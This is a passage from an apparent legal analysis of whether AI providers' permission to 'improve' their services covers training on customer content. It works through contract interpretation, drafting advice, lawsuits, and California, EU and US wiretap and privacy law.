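But the exception for flagged content supports a broader reading. It let Anthropic use that content "to improve our ability to detect" violations, "including training models" for its safety team, which makes training one way of improving something. The promise not to train therefore makes more sense as a limit on a broad permission than as evidence that the permission was narrow.

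Anthropic's current version, effective 8 October 2025, has almost the same list of purposes but adds "including training our models". "Including" normally introduces an example of what came before it. The phrase could apply only to the words just before it, about developing other products, which would make training a kind of development, not improvement. The comma before "including" suggests that it applies to the whole list. Training is allowed under both readings, so the difference doesn't affect Claude's users, but it would matter to someone who cited Anthropic's wording to interpret another company's clause that contains only "improve".

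The objection is weaker than it first appears, because a careful drafter may name training to remove doubt even when "improve" already covers it. The objection is strongest when a single contract lists "improve" and "train" as separate rights and grants the provider only one of them.

### How a court would read the words

California law governs Anthropic's consumer terms, Anthropic's business terms outside Europe, and OpenAI's consumer terms outside Europe. California's rules for interpreting contracts are similar to those in much of the English-speaking world, and they do not always favour the same side.

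Courts start with the ordinary meaning of the words. Someone who hears that ChatGPT has improved probably thinks of better answers, which usually come from a better model. For a chatbot, this favours reading "improve" to include training. That reading is less clear for a payroll program, where an ordinary customer might think of fewer crashes and a simpler menu.

When a specific term conflicts with a general one, the specific term prevails. Once a ChatGPT user opts out of training, OpenAI cannot train on her chats under its general right to improve its services. The rule applies only where the two terms conflict, so it does not extend the opt-out to evaluation.

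Courts also try to give every word some effect. If "improve" covered every new product, "develop" would add nothing, so "develop" should be read more broadly. This reasoning is less persuasive for a long list such as "provide, maintain, develop, and improve", because lawyers often include overlapping verbs to be safe.

A single adjective can change which content a training ban covers. Anthropic's business terms effective 1 May 2024 barred training on customer content "from paid Services". For "paid" to have any effect, content from unpaid use had to fall outside the ban. The current version drops the word, so the ban no longer depends on payment.

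OpenAI's agreement with the US government names training in addition to development and improvement. OpenAI could argue that the extra words must add something, so its promise to ordinary business customers, which omits them, is narrower. A court would probably give this argument little weight, since the two contracts have different parties and the government may just have wanted certainty.

Trade usage, the meaning that people in an industry usually give to a word, can override ordinary meaning. Among AI developers, using data to improve a service commonly includes training. OpenAI's Korean privacy policy gives training as an example of improvement. That usage would count against a software company that buys API access and knows the industry. Applying it to the tenant is less fair, because the tenant has no reason to know how AI developers use "improve".

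If the meaning is still uncertain, a court may interpret the clause against the party that wrote it. That would mean reading the permission in consumer terms narrowly and the ban in business terms broadly. The same verb could therefore cover less in OpenAI's consumer contract than in its business contract. In the EU and the UK, consumer law requires courts to give an unclear standard term the meaning most favourable to the consumer.

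The rule could help Claude users with the unclear exception for chats flagged for safety review. If a court could not decide whether the safety purposes listed in that exception limit the training, it should choose the reading in which they do.

Anthropic's business customers may not have this advantage. The May 2024 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provided that both sides would read the terms "mutually, with neither party considered the drafter", and the version online on 23 November 2026 has the same sentence. The clause makes sense for a contract that two legal departments have negotiated, but it also applies to a small developer who clicked "accept" and had no part in the drafting. The consumer terms of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such sentence.

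### Eight uses under three clauses

The table lists eight ways a provider might want to use the letting agency's letters and applies three clauses separately to each. The first clause bars the provider from training models on customer content, as Anthropic's business terms do. The second bars it from using the content to develop or improve the services, as OpenAI's do. The third, common in ordinary software contracts, allows it to use the content to improve the services. The agency has not agreed to anything further.

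| Use of the letters | Ban on "training models" | Ban on "developing or improving the services" | Permission to "improve" the services |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training of a new general model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Uncertain |
| Fine-tuning the model that all customers share | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Learning from employees' ratings | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
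| Training a safety classifier | Forbidden | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
| Evaluating a new version | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Debugging by staff | Not forbidden | Uncertain | Allowed |
| Aggregate statistics | Not forbidden | Uncertain | Allowed |
| Training on synthetic data derived from the letters | Uncertain | Forbidden | Probably allowed |

"Probably allowed" reflects the argument from "improve" to "train", which is persuasive but has little support from court rulings so far.

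Training a new general model improves the service the agency already uses if the new model will replace the old one in that service. If the provider is building the model for a separate product, "develop" describes the work better, and a permission only to improve may not cover it.

**Ratings.** Neither ban protects a rated letter if it becomes part of the feedback, a question that OpenAI's business agreement leaves open.

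**A safety classifier.** A classifier is a model, so a ban on training "models" covers it. A ban on training "generative models", the phrase in Anthropic's data policies for Claude Code, would not, because a classifier sorts text rather than writing it. A contract that bans improvement may still give the provider a separate right to prevent abuse. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (November 2023) did not list preventing abuse as a purpose, but the May 2025 agreement did. The addition gives OpenAI a stronger argument for training classifiers, although the ban on improvement remained.

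Testing a model is part of developing it, although it isn't training, because the results help the provider decide which version to release. The distinction between testing and training is less clear if engineers keep adjusting a model until it does well on the agency's letters, since the letters then influence the parameters even though nobody trained on them.

**Debugging.** An engineer who reads a letter to find out why the agency's upload failed is helping to provide the service, so a ban on improvement should not stop her. If she uses the same letter to redesign the upload feature for everyone, she is improving the service, even if she does both on the same afternoon.

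**Statistics.** A provider can count requests without reading them. Under its March 2024 terms for customers who reached Claude through Vertex, Google's AI platform, Anthropic collected data such as the volume of use, but "Usage Data excludes Customer Content" (Anthropic, 2024). Counting how many letters complain about damp raises the same doubt as OpenAI's topic labels, because the count contains none of the agency's text but software has to process the letters to produce it.

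A provider could create synthetic data by having a model read the agency's letters and write thousands of new ones that resemble them, then train on the new letters. A ban on training "on" customer content may not cover this, since the training set contains none of the agency's own text, but a ban on using customer content "to" improve the services does, because the provider used the letters to produce the training set. The confidentiality clause in Anthropic's business terms may also cover this when a training ban does not. It exempts information that Anthropic develops independently "without use of Confidential Information", and these synthetic letters would not qualify.

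A use that a contract does not expressly ban may still breach its other terms. Anthropic's business terms ban only training, but Anthropic disclaims any rights in customer content and may use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations. The terms give it no right to evaluate new models on customers' documents. A customer could therefore object to evaluation as a breach of confidentiality, even though it does not breach the ban on training. Consumers do not have this confidentiality protection.

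### What lawyers advise

Law firms mostly tell customers to assume that "improve" covers training. Venable writes that permission to "improve", "build" or "enhance" services can authorise training. Barnes & Thornburg's *Your SaaS Contract May Be Training Someone Else's AI on Your IP* calls "to improve our services" broad enough to include it.

These opinions are useful warnings, but they do not show how a court would rule. A lawyer who reviews a contract before a client signs it looks for the worst reading the other side could plausibly defend. If the client later sued, the same lawyer would probably argue that "improve" never meant training.

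The advice on drafting is more specific:

- Barnes & Thornburg recommend barring training, fine-tuning and benchmarking by name unless the customer expressly consents. Benchmarking is a form of evaluation, so this covers a use that a simple ban on training misses.
- National Law Review recommends separating customer documents from usage data and limiting the vendor's use of documents to providing and supporting the service. It also recommends giving the negotiated agreement priority over any terms that the vendor posts online.
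- Morgan Lewis suggests asking whether the vendor can retrain or purge a model on request. The firm points out that a company can own its data and still let the vendor benefit indefinitely from what a model has learned.
- Terms.Law proposes separate permissions for providing the service, improving it and training general models, so that consent to one does not imply consent to another.

National Law Review and Venable both caution about clauses that allow training on "de-identified" or "aggregated" data. Removing an agency's name from its pricing formula does not make the formula less valuable to a competitor. Venable suggests stating in the contract what the vendor must do to de-identify the data.

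Venable is also the most open to allowing some training. A customer that bans it completely may have a tool that never improves at the customer's own work. The firm's compromise is a private copy of the model, which the vendor trains on one customer's data for that customer alone. This may cost more, and the customer may miss improvements to the shared model. Venable also warns that a vendor that trains a shared model on personal data may become a controller, with further legal duties.

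A clause that followed most of this advice would bar the vendor from using customer content, or anything derived from it, to train, evaluate or otherwise develop or improve any model, product or service. It would make exceptions for repairing faults and for a model that only the customer uses. It would settle nearly all the uncertain cases in the table, but ratings would need another sentence saying that a rated conversation remains customer content. Vendors might well resist the ban on using customer content for safety classifiers, since they can learn from one customer's abuse how to protect others.

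Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms. National Law Review reports that many vendors will narrow their data clauses when a customer raises the issue clearly. A person signing up for a chatbot can't negotiate the terms.

### Khan v. Figma and other lawsuits

In November 2025 Raza Khan, a startup founder, sued Figma in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025), he alleged that Figma had trained its AI on customers' designs despite years of promises not to, and that it "never asked its customers for permission". Law360's *Khan v. Figma, Inc* (2025) lists the case as a contract dispute, although the complaint also included trade secret and unlawful access claims.

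Figma denied the allegation. LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training* quotes a spokesperson who said that the company did not train on customer data "without explicit authorization". Figma told customers in a 2024 email that a setting for content training would take effect on 15 August that year and would be on by default for teams with Starter and Professional plans. Administrators could turn it off to keep new content and edits out of training. A central question, on which the two sides may differ, is therefore whether a customer who never changed the setting gave explicit authorisation.

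Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer sent Khan's claims to arbitration in May 2026. Khan had accepted terms that let the arbitrator decide even whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, so the court did not rule on Figma's conduct or the wording of its terms.

An earlier case raised the meaning of "improve" more directly. In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn on behalf of its Premium customers for breach of contract and privacy violations. He alleged that LinkedIn had shared their private messages with third parties for AI training, despite promising to use personal data only to support and improve its platform (Insurance Journal, 2025). The claim rested on the assumption that this training did not improve the platform. LinkedIn said the suit had no merit, and De La Torre withdrew it nine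 days after filing, as Insurance Journal later reported. He kept the right to sue again, and the court never considered the argument.

A dispute between two companies may produce a more useful ruling. Fastcase, which licenses legal data, ended its agreement with Alexi, whose AI writes legal research memos, and sued it for breach of contract and other wrongs. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), the outcome may depend on broad terms such as "training" and "internal research". Alexi argues that its use fits both the agreement and the way the two companies behaved under it. The argument about behavior could matter to other customers. If a company knows that its vendor trains on its data and says nothing for years, a court may take the silence as evidence that both sides understood the contract to allow training.

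On 18 December 2025 the court refused Alexi's request for emergency access to Fastcase's updated data because it found the harm Alexi feared "too speculative". The decision did not depend on what the licence meant.

In March 2026 a federal court in California held that the Copyright Act did not displace Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic over the use of Reddit's content for training, and returned the case to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) notes that the ruling relied largely on Reddit's user agreements. Reddit's claim concerns what Anthropic took from its site, so it is unlikely to settle what "improve" means in a chatbot's terms.

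Arbitration clauses will keep many of the most relevant disputes out of court. OpenAI's consumer and business terms both require arbitration, as do Anthropic's business terms. Arbitrators usually decide in private, and their decisions do not bind anyone else, so two customers with identical contracts could get opposite answers without either finding out. Consumers can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days of creating an account, but few are likely to do this before they have a dispute.

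Anthropic's consumer terms are an exception, because they send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. They were still in force on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*. But they explicitly mention training, so a lawsuit over them would more likely test the exceptions for feedback and flagged chats than the meaning of "improve".

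## What privacy and wiretap law says about improvement

A contract only partly determines what a provider may do with customer content. Privacy law can allow a provider to use content to improve its service even if the contract doesn't mention it, and can forbid uses that the contract allows. Under wiretap law, a clause that lets a provider improve its products can be used as evidence that the provider was eavesdropping. These laws may also protect the tenant, who has no contract with the letting agency's AI provider.

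### California's improvement rule

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people stop a business from selling their personal information. Passing information to a service provider does not count as a sale, as long as the provider uses it only for certain purposes. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026), in force since 1 January 2026, list those purposes in section 7050.

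One purpose is internal use to create or improve the services that the service provider supplies to that business, even if the contract does not list this purpose. For example, if a letting agency in Sacramento buys software under a contract with no term on improvement, the vendor may use tenants' details to improve the software. The use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and the vendor may not use the information to perform services for anyone else.

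The regulations give two examples:

- An email marketing company may analyse how a client's customers respond to emails, improve its services and "offer those improved services to everyone". It may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's marketing.
- A delivery company may use the addresses it receives from businesses, and its experience of delivering to them, to identify faulty addresses. It may not compile those addresses to advertise for another business or to sell to data brokers.

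In both examples, the company may let all its customers benefit from what it learns, but it may not let other customers use the personal information itself. That distinction is harder to draw with a language model. A shared model that drafts better letters after training on the agency's correspondence looks like the improved email service. The delivery example also suggests that a vendor may learn from several clients' data together, as it must to train a shared model.

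However, the rule covers only the services the vendor provides to that business. A vendor that sells the agency a drafting tool could not rely on the rule to build a separate tenant-screening product from the letters. If the model memorises the tenant's name and illness and can repeat them to another landlord, the vendor is arguably using her information to serve that landlord. A vendor that could get the same improvement from letters without names would also struggle to show that it needed the originals.

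On this reading, a classifier that sorts letters by topic would probably be allowed. Training a general generative model on raw correspondence is doubtful, especially if the vendor sells the model for purposes far removed from letting. Neither example mentions AI models, so a vendor that relies on the regulations for general training takes a legal risk.

The improvement rule does not override a contractual ban, because section 7050 also requires service providers to comply with their contracts. OpenAI's promise not to use business content for improvement therefore still applies in California. However, the regulations require contracts to prohibit all uses except those the contract specifies and those "otherwise permitted by the CCPA and these regulations". If a vendor copies this phrase into its data processing addendum, the contract allows the uses that the improvement rule permits, unless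 another clause prohibits them.

If a vendor misuses the data, the business that hired it will usually argue that it had no reason to expect this. Under the regulations, the business might lose that defence if it never enforces its contract or uses its audit rights.

Section 7050 does not help people with personal ChatGPT accounts, because OpenAI is acting for itself there, not as another company's service provider. According to Prighter's copy of the statute, the CCPA lists improving a service and "internal research for technological development" among a company's business purposes. Californians can limit the use of sensitive information such as health data, but the regulations exempt uses that improve a company's own service, if they are reasonably necessary and proportionate. The CPPA gives the example of a car rental company that tests its text-recognition software on customers' driving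 licences. That example covers evaluation, and training might need a stronger justification. Still, this right may not keep a conversation about an illness out of training, so the opt-out in ChatGPT's settings is a safer choice.

### Purpose limitation in EU law

EU law has no equivalent of California's improvement rule. Under the purpose limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Every use also needs one of six legal bases, including consent, necessity for a contract and the organisation's legitimate interests.

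An organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the person has consented or a law allows the new use. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption.

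Suppose the letting agency is in Dublin and its software vendor wants to train a shared drafting model on its letters. That use has little connection to the original purpose, because the tenant wrote to get the damp repaired. She would not expect a software company to train a model on her letter. The letter also contains details of her health, and she could be harmed if the model repeated them. Removing names would help, but probably not enough to justify using the full text of a letter like hers. A count of how often the software misread a date would be much easier to justify.

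### When a processor acts for itself

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaches the regulation by deciding for itself why and how to use the data "shall be considered to be a controller" for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and has to inform people and respond to their requests. It could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles. A vendor that trains its own model on the data cannot avoid this by calling itself a processor in the contract.

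The agency, as the customer, also needs a legal basis for letting its vendor use tenants' data for the vendor's own purposes, because doing so discloses the data to another controller. A contract clause permitting this use does not provide that legal basis.

Danish schools ran into this problem with Google. The dispute began when a parent in Helsingør municipality complained about the Google account that a school had set up for his child. In July 2022 the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, banned Helsingør from using Google's school software, though it later suspended the ban. On 30 January 2024 it issued a decision covering 53 municipalities that used Google's Chromebooks and Workspace for Education software.

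Datatilsynet assessed each of Google's purposes separately and found that the municipalities could share pupils' data with Google so that it could provide the services, keep them secure and reliable, and meet its legal obligations. They had no legal basis for sharing data to help Google maintain and improve Workspace for Education, the ChromeOS operating system and the Chrome browser. They also had no legal basis for sharing data to help Google measure performance and develop new features in ChromeOS and Chrome.

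The reason was that Danish school law lets public schools use pupils' data for their task of educating them, but did not clearly authorise using it to help Google develop its products. Datatilsynet ordered the municipalities to comply by 1 August 2024. It suggested that they could stop sending the data, get Google to stop using it for these purposes, or wait for parliament to provide a clear legal basis. The municipalities chose to change their arrangement with Google so that it would no longer use pupils' data in these ways.

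The disputed data were largely usage data. Many AI contracts let the provider use such data for improvement, but in the EU data protection law still applies if the data relate to an identifiable person. The decision also treated maintenance, like improvement, as a forbidden use, although most contracts group maintenance with providing the service. A private company might get a different result, because it can rely on legitimate interests, while a school performing its public task cannot.

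In January 2022, the French regulator, the CNIL, issued guidance on how a private company could allow its processor to reuse data. The company, as controller, must first decide whether the specific new use is compatible with the original purpose, then authorise it in writing. It must assess each use separately, so it cannot give blanket permission, and it may refuse even a compatible use. People must be told about the reuse. The processor becomes the controller for the reuse and needs its own legal basis.

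The CNIL accepts that improving a cloud service could pass the compatibility test if the vendor adds safeguards, such as anonymising the data when the work doesn't require personal details. It considers marketing much less likely to pass. This is more permissive than the Danish decision might suggest, but it is hard to reconcile with a standard clause on unspecified "improvement" that thousands of customers accept with a click. A French company that opts in to training through OpenAI's API dashboard would need to do the compatibility assessment first.

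### Training on consumer chats in the EU

When OpenAI or Anthropic trains on personal accounts, the company is the controller from the start. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract. In its Guidelines 2/2019, finalised in October 2019, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national regulators, concluded that improving a service does not meet this test for most online services, even if the terms mention it. A user signs up for the service as it exists, and the company can deliver that service without using her data to improve it.

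In January 2023, the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €5.5 million for relying on its contract with users to process their data for service improvement and security. Permission in an EU consumer contract is therefore not enough by itself. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, let the company use content to develop and improve its services, but it still needs a legal basis outside the contract.

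Under the GDPR, the main legal bases for using customer content to improve models are consent and legitimate interests. A company relying on consent would have to ask first, since leaving a default setting unchanged is not valid consent. Legitimate interests suit an opt-out system better, because people have a right to object to the processing but don't have to agree to it first.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, accepts that developing an AI model can be a legitimate interest, but the company must pass a three-step test. First, it must identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant. Second, the training must be necessary for that interest, so it fails the test if the company could do as well with less personal data. Third, the company's interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people concerned. That balance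 depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as filtering out identifiers and offering an opt-out before training begins.

In the tenant's case, OpenAI can easily meet the first step, while the second is arguable. The third is the hardest because her prompts may describe her illness, her debts and her landlord's behaviour, and the landlord has never seen the training setting and cannot use it. Legitimate interests alone cannot justify using health data, because the GDPR requires an additional exception, such as explicit consent. A chatbot provider can filter out some medical details but can hardly find them all.

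The EU's highest court was also sceptical of improvement as a justification in a July 2023 judgment on Facebook's data collection. It accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest but doubted that this outweighed users' rights, given how much data Facebook collected and how little users expected it. That case involved tracking people across other websites, which is more intrusive than learning from what they type into a chatbot. The court's doubt still has some force for chatbots, though, because people confide so much in them.

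Under Opinion 28/2024, a regulator can also order a company that trained a model unlawfully to correct the problem, and in serious cases to delete the dataset or even the model. If the model contains personal data, another company that deploys it should check, as far as is appropriate, whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant, and a company that claims its model is anonymous needs evidence.

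In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. This would mostly confirm Opinion 28/2024. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out, which would relieve providers of a serious problem. Companies cannot yet rely on the proposal as a basis for training, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must first adopt it.

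### Vendors that listen in

American plaintiffs have also challenged improvement clauses under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretap law that forbids reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without every party's consent. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, so 10,000 callers could in theory claim $50 million.

Wiretap law does not apply to the parties to a conversation. Someone who types into ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI, so a wiretap claim does not fit an ordinary chat. It fits better when the AI company handles a conversation between two other parties, as when a tenant phones her letting agency and a vendor's software answers.

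The question then is whether the software counts as part of the agency or as an outsider. Two older California cases illustrate these possibilities. In one, the court held that a man who recorded his own phone call had not eavesdropped, because he was taking part in the conversation. In the other, a woman had asked someone to listen secretly to her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a claim against the listener, whom it called an "unannounced second auditor".

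Federal judges disagree about when an AI vendor counts as a third party under wiretap law. Some treat the vendor as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the data for its own benefit. Others treat it as a third party if it is capable of using the data that way, whether or not it does. Under this capability test, a right to use the data to improve its products can be enough to make the vendor a third party.

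### *Ambriz v. Google*

Google sells Cloud Contact Center AI, which answers customers' calls or transcribes them and suggests replies to a human agent. In *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California over a call to Verizon, the phone company. The judge dismissed the first complaint but allowed a new one. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that the amended case also covered calls to other companies, including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot.

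Google argued that it had only provided a tool and that it could not train its models on the calls without its business customers' permission. The judge rejected both arguments on 10 February 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that she adopted the capability test and found it enough that Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its AI models, whether or not it did.

This is a problem for the usual business terms. Google Cloud's ban on training without permission protects its customers, but it did not end the lawsuit against Google. If the customer can lift a ban, the vendor may still be able to use the data in future. It is less clear whether an absolute ban would help. If "capability" means technical ability, almost any vendor that receives a call on its servers has it, regardless of the contract. If it includes legal ability, a vendor that has given up all right to use the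 data could argue that it is only a tool, like a tape recorder.

The ruling allowed the plaintiffs to proceed but did not test their factual allegations, which a judge must accept as true at that stage. In August 2026, plaintiffs in what appears to be the same case were still at that stage, opposing another motion to dismiss, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). They argued that Google could not rely on consent that callers had supposedly given under the privacy policies of the companies they phoned.

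### *Taylor v. ConverseNow*

ConverseNow provides an AI voice assistant that takes orders for restaurants. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California. A voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and card number. She alleged that nobody told her another company was handling the call.

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), the plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on ConverseNow's own published statements. On its website, the company advertised that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day" because it processes millions of conversations a month. In its privacy policy, it reserved the right to use information for "improv[ing] our ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services". On 11 August, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these statements made ConverseNow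 a third party to the call under the capability test, and refused to dismiss the case.

ConverseNow also argued that the call was not confidential because "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied that Taylor had shared her financial details as well as her order, which was enough at this stage. Illston did not decide whether ConverseNow had broken the law.

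Taylor's claim would probably have survived under the extension test too, because she alleged that ConverseNow actually used the calls to improve its product. The choice of test matters more in *Ambriz*, where Google denied using calls that way.

Illston prefers the capability test because of the statute's structure. One clause forbids intercepting a communication, and a separate clause forbids using what the interceptor has learned. If a vendor counted as an interceptor only when it used the data, the clause about use would be nearly redundant. This is a good textual argument. The practical objection is that the test could classify ordinary hosting companies as eavesdroppers, even though they have no interest in the calls they store. Under Illston's reading, a plaintiff must still prove actual use to win under the separate clause.

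Other rulings show that much depends on what a plaintiff can find out about how a vendor itself uses the data. All but the last come from Illston's order. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes the last.

| Case | What the software did | Alleged use by the vendor | Did the vendor plausibly count as a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
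| *Graham v. Noom* (2021) | Recorded clicks and keystrokes on a website | None | No |
| *Yockey v. Salesforce* (2023) | Ran customer-service chats | Too little detail | No |
| *Yockey v. Salesforce*, amended (2024) | The same | Training AI models and improving products | Yes |
| *Gladstone v. Amazon* (2024) | Recorded and analysed calls to Capital One | Terms allowing use to "develop and improve" AI | Yes |
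| *Cody v. Ring* (2024) | Ran customer-service chats | "Generalized and vague" claims of harvesting chats | No |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* (2025) | Analysed calls to a company's support line | Ability to use the data, and actual use | Yes |

The result in *Yockey* changed after the plaintiff added details about how Salesforce trained its models, with no change needed to the software itself. In *Gladstone*, a case in Washington state, the evidence came from Amazon's own service terms. The judge also noted that nothing showed Amazon's software to be incapable of other uses, which suggests that a vendor who could prove its software was incapable of them might avoid liability. Deleting calls immediately would be better proof of this than promising not to use them for other purposes.

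The customer is also at risk, because the wiretap law covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. A restaurant or letting agency could therefore face a claim for using the vendor. A customer that negotiates a ban on using calls to improve the vendor's models protects itself as well as its callers.

### Otter.ai and other meeting assistants

Otter.ai makes an assistant that joins, records and transcribes video meetings. The person who enables it has an Otter account, but the other participants may not. In lawsuits from 2025 that the court combined into one case, participants allege that Otter recorded them without their consent and trained its speech-recognition and AI models on the recordings. They also allege that the company made voiceprints to recognise speakers in later meetings.

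Otter's privacy policy leaves users to get permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". According to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, Otter asks users to tick a box before its staff review a recording for training, but again expects them to get everyone else's permission. The policy also allows Otter to keep data for as long as its stated purposes require. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that one of these purposes is training, which has no natural end. A participant would have to connect two separate passages to work out that Otter could keep her words indefinitely.

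Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai go ahead in August 2026. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that these included claims under federal and California wiretap law and an Illinois law on biometric data. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

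Otter argued that it provides a service for the meeting host. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Lee found it plausible that Otter was a third party because it allegedly kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing models. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates this as a holding that Otter was an eavesdropper, because Otter can still dispute the facts. It also explains that a plaintiff who claims a conversation was confidential has to describe what it was about, and that calling it "private" or "sensitive" is not enough.

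Plaintiffs have since used similar arguments against other companies. One complaint is against Granola, a notetaker that captures sound from the user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. The complaint concerns a default much like those in consumer terms. On certain plans, Granola allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). Other people in the meeting cannot opt out because they have no account.

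A caller has brought a claim against SoundHound, whose voice agent allegedly answered her call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that this did not tell her an AI company would use it for its own purposes. Bleicher and Landis note that she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, including its statements about improving services, to show that the company was more than the restaurant's tool. A company that discloses that it uses calls to improve its services, as a way to satisfy privacy law, may therefore give plaintiffs their best evidence. Hiding this use would be worse, so it is sensible to tell callers about it before the conversation starts.

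### How far the wiretap theory reaches

Federal wiretap law is harder to use than California's because it generally requires only one participant's consent, which the host who switches on a notetaker can usually give. The plaintiff suing Granola relies on an exception for interceptions made in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and argues that breaking California's privacy laws qualifies.

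Federal law also exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, decided in January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over a phone service that transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas report that the court considered this analysis essential to a service sold as an "AI-powered business communications platform". The reasoning protects AI used to provide the phone service. It would offer less protection to a vendor that kept the recordings to train a model for other products, since the court distinguished cases in which companies used intercepted content for separate purposes such as advertising.

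Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit over Google's decision to turn on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. The plaintiffs had alleged what Gemini "could have" learned from their messages but did not identify anything it had accessed. Wen, a class-action lawyer, concludes that what an AI tool could do does not count as an injury. The judge also refused to consider an injunction, because users could switch the features off. The plaintiffs have amended their complaint.

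*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) argues that an appeals court had already undermined *Ambriz* in August 2025 by holding in *Popa v. Microsoft* that routine website tracking had caused no actual harm. That conclusion seems too broad. The capability test determines whether a vendor is an outsider to a conversation, while the injury requirement concerns what happened to the plaintiff. In *Ambriz* and *Taylor*, the vendors allegedly did listen to real calls, and only their later use of the recordings was in doubt. The judge in the Otter case found that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was a plausible injury. Plaintiffs can also sue in California's state courts, as the SoundHound caller did, and those courts may be less strict about injury.

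Vendors have begun to win at later stages too. *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) reports that a federal judge granted summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, to Papa John's and its call-centre contractor Cognizant in a case that could narrow California's wiretap law. The rulings against Google, ConverseNow and Otter all came before the parties had tested the evidence, so it is still unclear how many of these claims would succeed at trial.

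### Health, school and children's data

A US vendor that handles patient records for a hospital or clinic may use them only as its contract and HIPAA allow. The vendor may de-identify the records only if the contract permits it. Once it has properly de-identified them, HIPAA no longer applies, and the vendor can use the data for training. HIPAA generally does not cover what patients type into a consumer chatbot. Two recent California lawsuits, *Saucedo v. Sharp Healthcare* and *Stewart v. Kurien*, allege that AI tools recorded medical visits without consent and wrote notes falsely stating that the patients had agreed.

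Schools that receive US federal funding must ask parents before sharing pupils' records with a vendor, unless the vendor does work the school would otherwise do itself, under the school's direct control. The vendor may use the records only for that work, which leaves little room for training a general model. California's law on school software bans targeted advertising and selling pupils' information, but it expressly lets a company use that information to develop and improve its own site, service or app. This statute therefore permits the same use that Danish schools could not allow Google, though a school's contract or federal law may still forbid it.

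For children under 13, US law requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects their personal information. When the Federal Trade Commission updated the rules in 2025, it explained that giving children's data to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, so it needs separate parental consent. A service that uses the data for its own training does not need that second consent, but it cannot keep the data indefinitely. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The settlement also bars Amazon from creating or improving any data product with recordings that people have asked it to delete.

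## How providers change the terms

The letting agency and its tenant can each check which terms apply to a conversation today, but most providers reserve the right to change those terms. The default on training can therefore change while an account still holds old conversations. The amendment clause determines how much warning customers get and whether they have to agree. Consumer law may limit what the provider can do with data it collected under the old terms.

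### Amendment clauses

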